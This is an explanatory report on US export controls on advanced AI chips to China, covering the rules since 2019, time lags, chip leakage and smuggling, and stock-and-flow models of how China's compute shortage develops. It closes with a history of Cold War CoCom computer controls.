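# Time lags and leakage in export controls on advanced computing

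## What the controls restrict and how delay is defined

Export controls on advanced computing limit who in other countries may obtain a nation's most powerful chips and the machines that make them. The United States has applied such controls to all of China since October 2022. They mainly cover AI chips, the processors that do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence models. The aim is to limit compute, the computing power available to an AI developer. This is meant to slow Chinese work on frontier models, the most capable models at a given date.

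Controls of this kind take time to have an effect. Companies keep the chips they already own, and suppliers soon find products that the rules do not cover. Restricted chips also continue to reach China through both legal and illegal routes.

### What AI chips do and who makes them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train one, a developer feeds it text or images, measures how far its output is from the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this until it has gone through trillions of words. Nearly all of this work is multiplying tables of numbers. Most of the multiplications are independent, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of AI chips together for weeks or months. These chips must constantly exchange results, so the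 speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

Answering a user's request takes far less computation than training the model, but answering many requests takes a lot. A chip generating text spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data fast enough. A developer short of compute has to choose between bigger training runs, more experiments and more customers.

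Few companies can make advanced AI chips, the memory they use, or the machines that produce them. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips, and AMD is its main American rival. Neither owns a chip factory, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes their chips, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China has its own chip designers, above all Huawei with its Ascend chips, but the Chinese factories that produce these chips use older equipment. This concentration makes export controls practical, because the United States can reach most of the supply by regulating a handful of firms.

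The case for doing so is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, argued in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that a foreign state with enough computing power could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional arms, conduct cyber-espionage, and spread disinformation. (The document uses "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order changed the official term.) BIS also aims to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, as it said in the press release for the same rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Selling widely conflicts with withholding technology from China, and US policy since 2022 has alternated between the two.

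### How an export control works

BIS scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers and gets the same score, so a maker can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision. Since late 2023, exporting a data-centre chip to China has required a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area also need one.

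How strict a licence requirement is depends on how officials review the applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless there is an exceptional reason to approve, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits. BIS can therefore loosen or tighten a control a great deal through the review policy alone, without changing the threshold.

Other rules target particular buyers. Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026) describes the Entity List as a trade restriction list of foreign individuals, companies and organisations that may threaten US national security. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company items they could otherwise ship freely. A weakness of the list is that it identifies companies by name, so a new company with a new name is not on it.

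TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so these controls would achieve little if US export rules applied only within the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods from any foreign factory that used certain American technology, software or equipment, as practically every advanced chip factory does. BIS has been redrawing many of the controls around this rule, but it kept the worldwide reach for advanced computing when it rewrote them in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

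### The rules since 2019

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. Foreign factories could still make chips to Huawei's designs, so in 2020 the department extended the foreign direct product rule to cover those chips, and TSMC stopped supplying the company.

On 7 October 2022 BIS went from restricting one company to restricting a whole country, publishing controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China. It revised them in October 2023. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the revision as an effort to close loopholes in the earlier rule. The revision took effect on 17 November 2023 and also blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they took delivery.

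The next large step was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published on 5 December 2024. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, added to the controls on chipmaking equipment and extended the controls' reach over foreign-made goods. Several more rules followed in the last weeks of the Biden administration and the first weeks of the second Trump administration, according to Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), another law firm's overview.

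One of them, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system for AI chips and controlled the weights of some models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the compliance date for most of it. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster observes that during the eighteen months in between, it was unclear which parts still applied, because some had only codified older guidance.

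In April 2025, the government halted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits for China, and let them resume three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026 it made it possible to sell China a much stronger chip, the H200. It tightened the controls again with a rule, in force from 19 November, that restricts large-scale renting of chips in foreign data centres by Chinese companies.

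### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, moved a class of chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives two examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. The rule left the licensing threshold unchanged, so some of the chips it covers have more than four times the TPP that triggers a licence.

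The conditions are long, and several of them matter for how much compute could reach China:

- The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users.
- Exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States since the chip went on sale, measured in aggregate TPP.
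- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment before it leaves.
- The chips may not go to military users, nor may such users get remote access to them.
- The buyer must explain how it screens its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, Russia and Iran among them.

Under the half-share condition, the permitted volume rises with American sales, so the H200's allowance stops growing once American buyers move on to newer chips. A company also cannot design a new chip to fit under the threshold and sell it only in China, because a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero.

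The rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, as does anyone re-exporting them to China from a third country. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on their way to China to qualify for case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs in parallel on semiconductors that meet the same performance thresholds.

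BIS expected about a hundred extra licence applications a year. Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence by December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that draws on Bloomberg.

### The AI Overwatch Act

All of these measures are agency rules, which an administration can drop as quickly as it adopts them. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill from the Republican senator Jim Banks, would put part of the policy into law. According to Faisal, it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is Nvidia's generation after the H200. The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it has language against remote use of chips in overseas data centres.

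On 5 December 2026 the AI OVERWATCH Act was close to becoming law but had not yet been enacted. It was part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (WBIW, 2026) reported that Banks had secured its place in the Senate's version in July. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) lists two companion bills on the same path, one on chipmaking equipment and one on the security of exported chips, and reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three. Getting the measures through the House was harder. In late August, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that three conservative groups were pressing House leaders to accept the Senate's measures. By mid-October the full House had passed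 its own defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares that bill's Asia provisions with those of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal calls this the last approval the bills needed. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, expects them to pass by the end of the year. His forecast seems right, though a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

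### Three kinds of delay

People who say that the controls "take time to work" may mean different things, and evidence for one claim often does not support another.

**Response lag** is the time between the appearance of a gap in the rules and the rule that closes it. The clearest case began with the October 2022 rule, in which BIS restricted chips that reached both a computing performance threshold and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second on their links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its two best products, the A100 and the H100, to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the results in China as the A800 and the H800. The H800 had the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and the slower links made much difference only in large clusters, where chips spend much of their time exchanging data.

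The rules BIS announced on 17 October 2023 dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under control. The lag from publication of the first rule on 7 October 2022 was 375 days to the announcement and 406 days to the general effective date. Nvidia told investors that the government had applied the requirement to its chips immediately, on 23 October, a lag of 381 days. The choice of date makes little difference here, but it can matter a good deal when a supplier learns of a coming rule and rushes to ship orders before it takes effect.

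Legal procedure explains little of that year. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for comments, and both the January and the November rules of 2026 took effect on the day of publication. Officials spend the time noticing a gap, agreeing that it matters and drafting a fix. Habit may also play a part. In 2023 the trade press expected updates "at least annually", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and a yearly cycle can leave a gap open for up to a year even if officials spot it at once. Adding a company to the Entity List also takes time, and in June 2026 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill to speed that up.

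**Stock lag** is the time between a control taking effect and the first date on which lack of compute limits what a developer can do. It exists because a control restricts the compute flow, the chips a country or company adds in a given period, but not the compute stock, the chips it already has. H800s already in China kept working after November 2023, when selling more of them there without a licence became illegal. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024.

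The length of the stock lag depends on how many chips a developer already has, how many more it can get, and how fast its needs grow. Suppose, for example, that a developer owns 40,000 H100-equivalents (H100e, a unit that expresses any chip's computing power as a number of H100s) when a control begins. Its largest project needs 10,000 H100e, and that need doubles every year. With no new chips, the developer runs short after two years. If it still receives 10,000 H100e a year, it runs short after about two years and nine months. The new chips add a quarter of the original stock every year but delay the shortage by only about nine months, because the need grows exponentially while the total stock grows linearly. If the need grew more slowly, the same supply would delay the shortage much longer.

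A stock lag starts on a date given in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Its end is much harder to identify, because outsiders do not see when a company gives up a training run for lack of chips, and the company may have reasons to exaggerate or hide the shortage.

**Model gap** is the number of months by which one group's best models trail another's on the same measure. If an American model first reaches some score in January and a Chinese one first matches it in July, the gap on that measure is six months. Of the three quantities, this one is closest to the policy's purpose but least informative about the effect of the controls alone, because talent, data, published research and access to a rival's model outputs also affect it. The gap can stay small while compute is scarce if the trailing group finds methods that need less of it, and it can widen for reasons unrelated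 to chips.

### Leakage, legal and illegal

Leakage is any route by which a controlled party still gets restricted computing power. Smuggling is only one of many such routes, though much public discussion uses the words interchangeably.

Some leakage is legal. A company may stockpile, buying chips in bulk before a control takes effect, or use remote access, renting chips in another country and using them over a network. Until the revision of October 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could buy chips that its parent could not. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, is on the Entity List, but as of December 2026 suppliers could still sell AI chips to its American affiliate, Aivres, without a licence because, as McGuire explains, the rules do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

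Other leakage happens through diversion, in which goods sold for an allowed destination or user are then moved to a forbidden one. Diversion that breaks the law is smuggling. The case in the news at the end of 2026 concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to McGuire, suppliers shipped it billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence because it was a Singaporean firm on paper. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that he did not know at the time of any diversion by Megaspeed.

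The rules change, so the same transaction can be lawful one month and illegal the next. Sometimes it is also unclear what the rules prohibited at the time. In its November 2026 rule, BIS made assertions about the legality of data centres that had already been serving Chinese customers remotely, which the law firm Morrison Foerster called "significant but contestable". Any estimate of illegal leakage therefore depends on how the law is read at a given date, whereas an estimate of total leakage needs only a count of chips and users.

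Substitution is a separate category, in which a developer replaces the restricted item with domestic chips, weaker permitted chips or more efficient methods. The distinction is not always clear. The H800 was legally a weaker permitted chip, and so a substitute, but it matched the H100 on TPP, the measure that BIS adopted a year later.

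## Models of delay and leakage

A simple stock-and-flow model shows roughly how long the stock lag lasts and how fast a developer falls behind once it ends.

### Stock, flow and need

A country's compute stock next year is this year's stock, less the chips that fail or that owners retire, plus the chips it buys legally, the chips its own industry makes and the chips that smugglers bring in:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + legal purchases + domestic output + smuggled chips

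A control cuts legal purchases, but it may raise domestic output and smuggling. The stock lag ends when the need overtakes the stock.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates most of the terms in this sum for China up to about the end of 2025. It counts about 460,000 H100e of legal purchases, 904,000 of domestic output and 452,000 of smuggled chips, for a total of 1.8 million. About a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad bring the total to 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion ChinaTalk article reached nearly the same figure by estimating how much compute Chinese developers seem to need. Rented chips help meet that need, but they are not part of the stock because a rule change can end access to them immediately.

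### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. On the day a control begins, a lab in the controlled country can gather S = 8 times the compute that a frontier training run needs at that time. The compute needed for a frontier run grows by a factor of g = 4 a year.

The first case is a frozen stock, with no new chips and no retirements. The need grows fourfold each year, so it reaches 8 after 1.5 years, since 4^1.5 = 4 × √4 = 8. In general, the stock lag is ln S / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

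If leakage and domestic output double the stock each year (h = 2) while the need still quadruples, the lab's headroom only halves each year. The stock lag is then ln S / ln(g/h) = ln 8 / ln 2 = 3 years.

| Years after the control | Frontier need | Frozen stock | Stock that doubles yearly | Time gap with the doubling stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 | none |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 32 | none |
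| 3 | 64 | 8 | 64 | none |
| 4 | 256 | 8 | 128 | 6 months |
| 5 | 1,024 | 8 | 256 | 1 year |

The last column gives the age of the frontier run that the lab can now match. In year 5 the lab can manage a run of 256 units, which the frontier reached in year 4, so it is a year behind in compute. The frontier takes ln h / ln g = 0.5 years to grow as much as the lab's stock grows in a year, so the lab falls another 1 − ln h / ln g = 0.5 years behind every year. With a frozen stock it would fall another full year behind every year.

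In this model, stockpiling only delays the shortage, while continuing leakage also slows the decline that follows. A lab that doubles its stock just before the control gains half a year if the stock then freezes, or a full year if the stock keeps doubling. After that, it falls behind as fast as it would have without the stockpile.

But leakage has to keep growing to do this. To double each year, a stock of 8 needs 8 new units in the first year, 16 in the second and 64 in the fourth. If smugglers deliver the same number of chips every year, h falls towards 1. Leakage prevents the shortage permanently only if h is at least as large as g.

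### What measured growth rates imply

The best-known figure for g comes from *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates by the research institute Epoch AI. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Some of that growth comes from running chips for longer, so the number of chips a lab needs at one time grows more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

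The starting value of S is for October 2022. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers had acquired about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by then, though it considers this one of its less certain figures. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a CSIS paper by Barath Harithas, says that training GPT-4, the frontier model of the time, took about 25,000 chips. If those were A100s, as most accounts say, China had enough for about eight GPT-4 runs. A starting value of 8 is therefore reasonable for the country but far too high for any one company. DeepSeek, for example, owned 10,000 A100s, two-fifths of the number used for GPT-4.

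The growth of the Chinese stock, h, is harder to estimate. By ChinaTalk's figures, the chips inside the country grew from a very small base of about 63,000 H100e in October 2022 to 1.8 million at the end of 2025, or 2.8-fold a year. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur project much slower growth, 46% a year from 2023 to 2028.

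With S = 8, these rates give the lags below, counted from October 2022. Each cell also shows how fast the compute gap grows once the shortage begins.

| Yearly growth of the stock (h) | Need grows 3.3 times a year | Need grows 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 1.7 years, then 12 months a year | 1.3 years, then 12 months a year |
| 1.5 | 2.6 years, then 8 months a year | 1.7 years, then 9 months a year |
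| 2 | 4.2 years, then 5 months a year | 2.3 years, then 7 months a year |
| 2.8 | 13 years, then 2 months a year | 3.6 years, then 4 months a year |

If the need grew fivefold and the stock 2.8-fold, China's pooled chips ran short in the spring of 2026. If the need grew only 3.3-fold, the chips would last until about 2035. When h is close to g, a modest error in either one moves the date by years, so these rates are a much better guide to the direction of the effect than to its timing.

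The shorter lags seem more likely, because the stock is very unlikely to have kept growing at 2.8 times a year in 2026. That growth would have required about 3.3 million new H100e, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, to make 880,000. Legal H200 sales and smuggling would have had to supply most of the rest.

No single Chinese lab has all of the country's chips. Harithas argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute for at least one lab to match American labs. He thinks China can do this for training runs of about 100,000 chips, and possibly for runs several times larger, by combining smuggled, modified and domestic chips. He expects this method to fail around 2030, when a single run may need millions of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that holds the equivalent of about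 81,000 H100 chips, while the largest known American data centre holds the equivalent of 1.5 million.

### Better algorithms

The simple model equates compute with capability, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines who gains from this. It combines cheaper hardware and better algorithms into one quantity, compute efficiency, which is the performance a developer gets for a given investment in training. When compute efficiency rises, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead (the performance effect).

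Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical "Capability X" that nobody can yet build. As efficiency improves, a large investor builds it first, then a mid-sized company, and finally an individual. By then, the large investor has moved on to something better. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, for example, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Efficiency can be added to the worked example as a third growth rate, e. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year and that everyone benefits equally. The shortage still begins after three years, because e raises both sides' effective compute by the same factor. But the gap in capability, measured in time, then grows by 1 − ln(he) / ln(ge) = 1 − ln 6 / ln 12, or a little over three months a year instead of six. A trailing lab reaches the previous year's frontier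 mostly because algorithms improve.

The value of e is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60, the gap in the example would grow by only about six weeks a year.

An export control can keep one country behind another for a long time, but it can only delay that country's access to a particular capability. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the largest investors and spread later, and they want governments to use the time in between to prepare defences.

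Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that equal access to better algorithms is a generous assumption. Leading companies now publish little about their methods, and their budgets have grown faster than everyone else's, so their lead may widen faster than the formula predicts. But the lead narrows on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, because the leader eventually cannot improve further and others catch up. It also narrows when a developer publishes its model's weights, because people who could not have paid for the training run can then use the result. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few.

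### Serving users and replacing old chips

H100-equivalents (H100e) measure arithmetic speed, so they are a better guide to training capacity than to capacity for serving users. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, so China's H100e total understates its capacity for serving users.

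The need for computing to serve models is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks step by step, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. New chips have improved faster at running agents than at arithmetic, so a country that relies on older chips can fall behind in serving agents even if its H100e total keeps pace. A lab that runs short of computing capacity may limit use of its models or cancel experiments long before it gives up a large training run.

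AI chips typically last three to six years, according to Epoch AI. If a stock doubles every year, chips bought five years ago make up less than 2% of it, so their failure hardly matters. If no chips are added, the stock eventually shrinks to nothing. On Epoch AI's estimate, the last A100s that China bought before October 2022 will be gone by 2028. Ignoring retirements therefore makes little difference when a control leaks badly, but understates the control's effect when it doesn't. ChinaTalk does not subtract worn-out chips, and it warns that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips.

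New chips also take time to come into use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a lag of one or two quarters between sale and operation. On that basis, only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 were running. A cut in sales therefore takes some months to affect even a lab that is already short of compute.

### Three rival claims

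People who accept all of this arithmetic can still disagree about the controls, because they expect different values of h.

One view is that export controls take effect late but have a growing effect. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, argues this in response to those who saw DeepSeek's cheap and capable models as proof that the controls had failed. Lin and Heim point out that DeepSeek relied on A100s from before the controls and on H800s, which the first rule did not cover. In their view, controls impose cumulative constraints rather than absolute barriers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* likewise predicts that China's chip shortage will worsen as demand rises.

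This view predicts a quiet period followed by a gap in compute that widens every year. Chinese labs should increasingly complain of shortages, ration their services and accept inferior domestic chips. The gap between models should also widen, but more slowly. Unless the view's supporters give a date for these effects, they can explain away any result by saying that more time is needed. Lin and Heim's explanation worked well in early 2025 but explains less with each new Chinese model.

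By late 2026, some forecasters were giving dates. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may trail by up to nine months. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that CNBC expects the gap could widen through 2027. Both also cite the American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs, so chips will be only part of the reason if the gap does widen.

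A second view is that leakage cancels the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling has undermined enforcement and that developers can now improve models through better algorithms, without the best chips. If this view is right, h is about equal to g, China's share of the world's compute should hold steady, and the gap between models should stay flat however long the controls last.

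The leakage is large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But to prevent a shortage, leakage would have to grow about as fast as the frontier, and ChinaTalk's estimates of smuggling rise only 2.2-fold from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to change the balance much. So leakage has probably postponed the shortage without preventing it. Chatham House's point about algorithms is stronger because it does not depend on smuggling. A high value of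 e would keep the gap between models small even with perfect enforcement.

A third view is that controls backfire by pushing China to build its own industry sooner than it otherwise would have. Experts quoted in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle, said that tighter restrictions add to Beijing's incentive to develop its own advanced chips while limiting its access to foreign ones in the short term. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao in the state-run *Global Times* made a similar point about demand for affordable AI services. Buyers who cannot get Nvidia chips also give Chinese makers revenue and practice.

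The controls backfire on compute only if China's domestic output under them exceeds the domestic output and imports it would have had without them. On present figures, this is a long way off. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. It is also hard to tell how much of China's chipmaking effort the controls caused, since Beijing was spending heavily on chip independence well before 2022. The controls could still backfire in the 2030s, and no evidence from this decade can rule that out.

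In another version of the backfire argument, scarcity makes Chinese researchers more inventive. Lin and Heim answer that American companies also work on efficiency, and that small start-ups would lead the field if having less compute produced better research. This shows that scarcity is a handicap overall, but it could still affect which problems people work on. Once Chinese researchers publish a method they discovered under that pressure, everyone can use it.

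### What a delay is worth

Even a control that works as intended only delays rivals, and the value of the delay depends on what happens during it. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the controls began, and Tal Feldman asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for a long time. Superintelligence here means AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. They argued that if it is achievable, rivals could not quickly imitate it, and the United States should tighten its controls as far as it can enforce them.

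Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) accepts that the policy depends on this question but gives the opposite answer. It argues that the gains from scaling had stalled, that the leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that future progress would come from useful applications. It cites GLM-5, a Chinese model with coding abilities similar to those of American models, whose maker, Zhipu, relied entirely on domestic chips. On this view, a few years' delay would gain the United States little, while American chipmakers would lose the high end of the world's biggest chip market to Chinese competitors.

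The premise has not held up. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. By October 2026, OpenAI's researchers were roughly doubling their use of coding agents every month. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, at the center of the debate over American technology controls.

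That makes a lead more valuable, but a new control on a country with a large stock is most useful if AI becomes decisive at some intermediate date. In the worked example, if the decisive moment comes two years after the control begins, the other country's lab has all the compute it needs and the control has achieved nothing. If it comes after five years, the lab is a year behind in compute. If it comes after twenty, domestic industry may have closed the gap.

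Chinese labs that have used up their stock and are already short of chips would notice a cut in new supply within months, so a restriction imposed at the end of 2026 may take effect much faster than the one of October 2022 did.

The assumption that both sides gain equally from better algorithms could also fail if AI begins to improve itself. Barnett points out that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress simply by running. The country with more chips could run more of these models, so its algorithms would improve faster than its rival's. A small lead in compute might then grow instead of fading as methods spread.

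Brookings' case for selling H200s to China is weaker than it looks, even if progress plateaus. If the money is in applications, companies need chips to run them, and the H200s would serve customers in China and abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that Chinese companies could use such chips to build data centres around the world that compete with American ones. The United States would gain chip sales but might lose some cloud business.

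## Soviet computing under CoCom

The Cold War was the longest real-world test of export controls on computing. From 1949 the United States and its allies tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and Soviet computing fell years behind. Researchers still disagree about how much of that lag the controls caused, because Soviet industry also made poor use of the Western technology it did obtain.

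### How CoCom worked

The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their restrictions through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, explain that CoCom remained an informal "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technologies, including computers, software, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. Each decision applied to every member at the same time, and each government enforced it under its own laws.

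A CoCom member could sell a listed item if the committee granted an exception, which required the member to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. During the détente of the 1970s, exceptions rose to thousands a year. Under one, the Nixon administration let an American company sell precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of their missiles. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its partners did too, and some ignored the rules.

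Of CoCom's 17 members, only the United States controlled re-exports, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. Once a computer had legally reached a neutral country, usually only American law still restricted its re-export, and American officials had little power to enforce that law abroad.

### How the computer rules changed

CoCom began to control computer sales in 1958, according to *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025). The system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the list of controlled goods was narrow, but by then European and Japanese companies were building computers and wanted to sell them. In November 1968 Britain proposed looser rules for computers not intended for space or weapons work. The British government was paying for about half of private companies' research on high-performance computers, so it had a stake in their exports. The American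 delegate rejected the proposal, arguing that communist countries could use such machines to develop nuclear weapons and deliver missiles.

The United States relaxed its controls in stages, first allowing licences in 1967 for production lines that made low-performance computers in Eastern Europe, then easing its policy towards the Soviet Union in 1969. That year, CoCom members stopped licensing 42 items to China while simplifying the procedure for selling the same items to the Soviet Union. By March 1975 they had ended this difference in treatment for every item except computers.

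The rules tightened again around 1980. The immediate reason was the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but American thinking had already changed. In 1976 the Bucy Report, a Defense Department study, argued that the controls should cover the know-how to design and manufacture products more than the products themselves. It even favoured controlling ordinary commercial computers, because their wide use would better prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. In the 1980s the department insisted on restricting personal computers, which, as *The Economist* pointed out, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places".

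CoCom disbanded in 1994, and the much looser Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it two years later. The United States kept its own limits on supercomputer exports.

### Supercomputers under safeguards

As a compromise during détente, CoCom members could sell the most powerful computers to a Soviet institute if it accepted safeguards meant to keep them on civilian work. These typically fixed the computer's location and purpose and gave the seller's staff enough access to check what it was running. The historian Mario Daniels, who studied these sales in *Safeguarding Détente* (2022), called the result a "special, unusually elaborate international regime" (quoted in Gong).

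An early case was the sale of two large British computers to the high-energy physics institute at Serpukhov, south of Moscow. The United States objected at first, then dropped its objection in 1971 after Britain agreed to monitor how the institute used them.

The safeguards had to cover how a computer was used, because a physicist tracing particles and an engineer simulating a warhead can work on the same machine. But even perfect monitoring of one computer could not show what it made possible elsewhere. An institute that moved its physics onto a new British computer freed its older Soviet ones for other work. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips has the same weakness, since a Chinese company that uses its H200s for approved customers can use its domestic chips to serve anyone.

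Some machines were too powerful to sell on any terms. In 1977 the Carter administration rejected an application from Control Data Corporation, a leading American supercomputer maker, to sell its Cyber 76 for weather forecasting in Moscow. Control Data's chief executive, Norris, complained that the Defense Department's "inconsistent" handling of computer exports to Central and Eastern Europe had created an "adversarial" relationship with industry (Phenomenal World, 2021).

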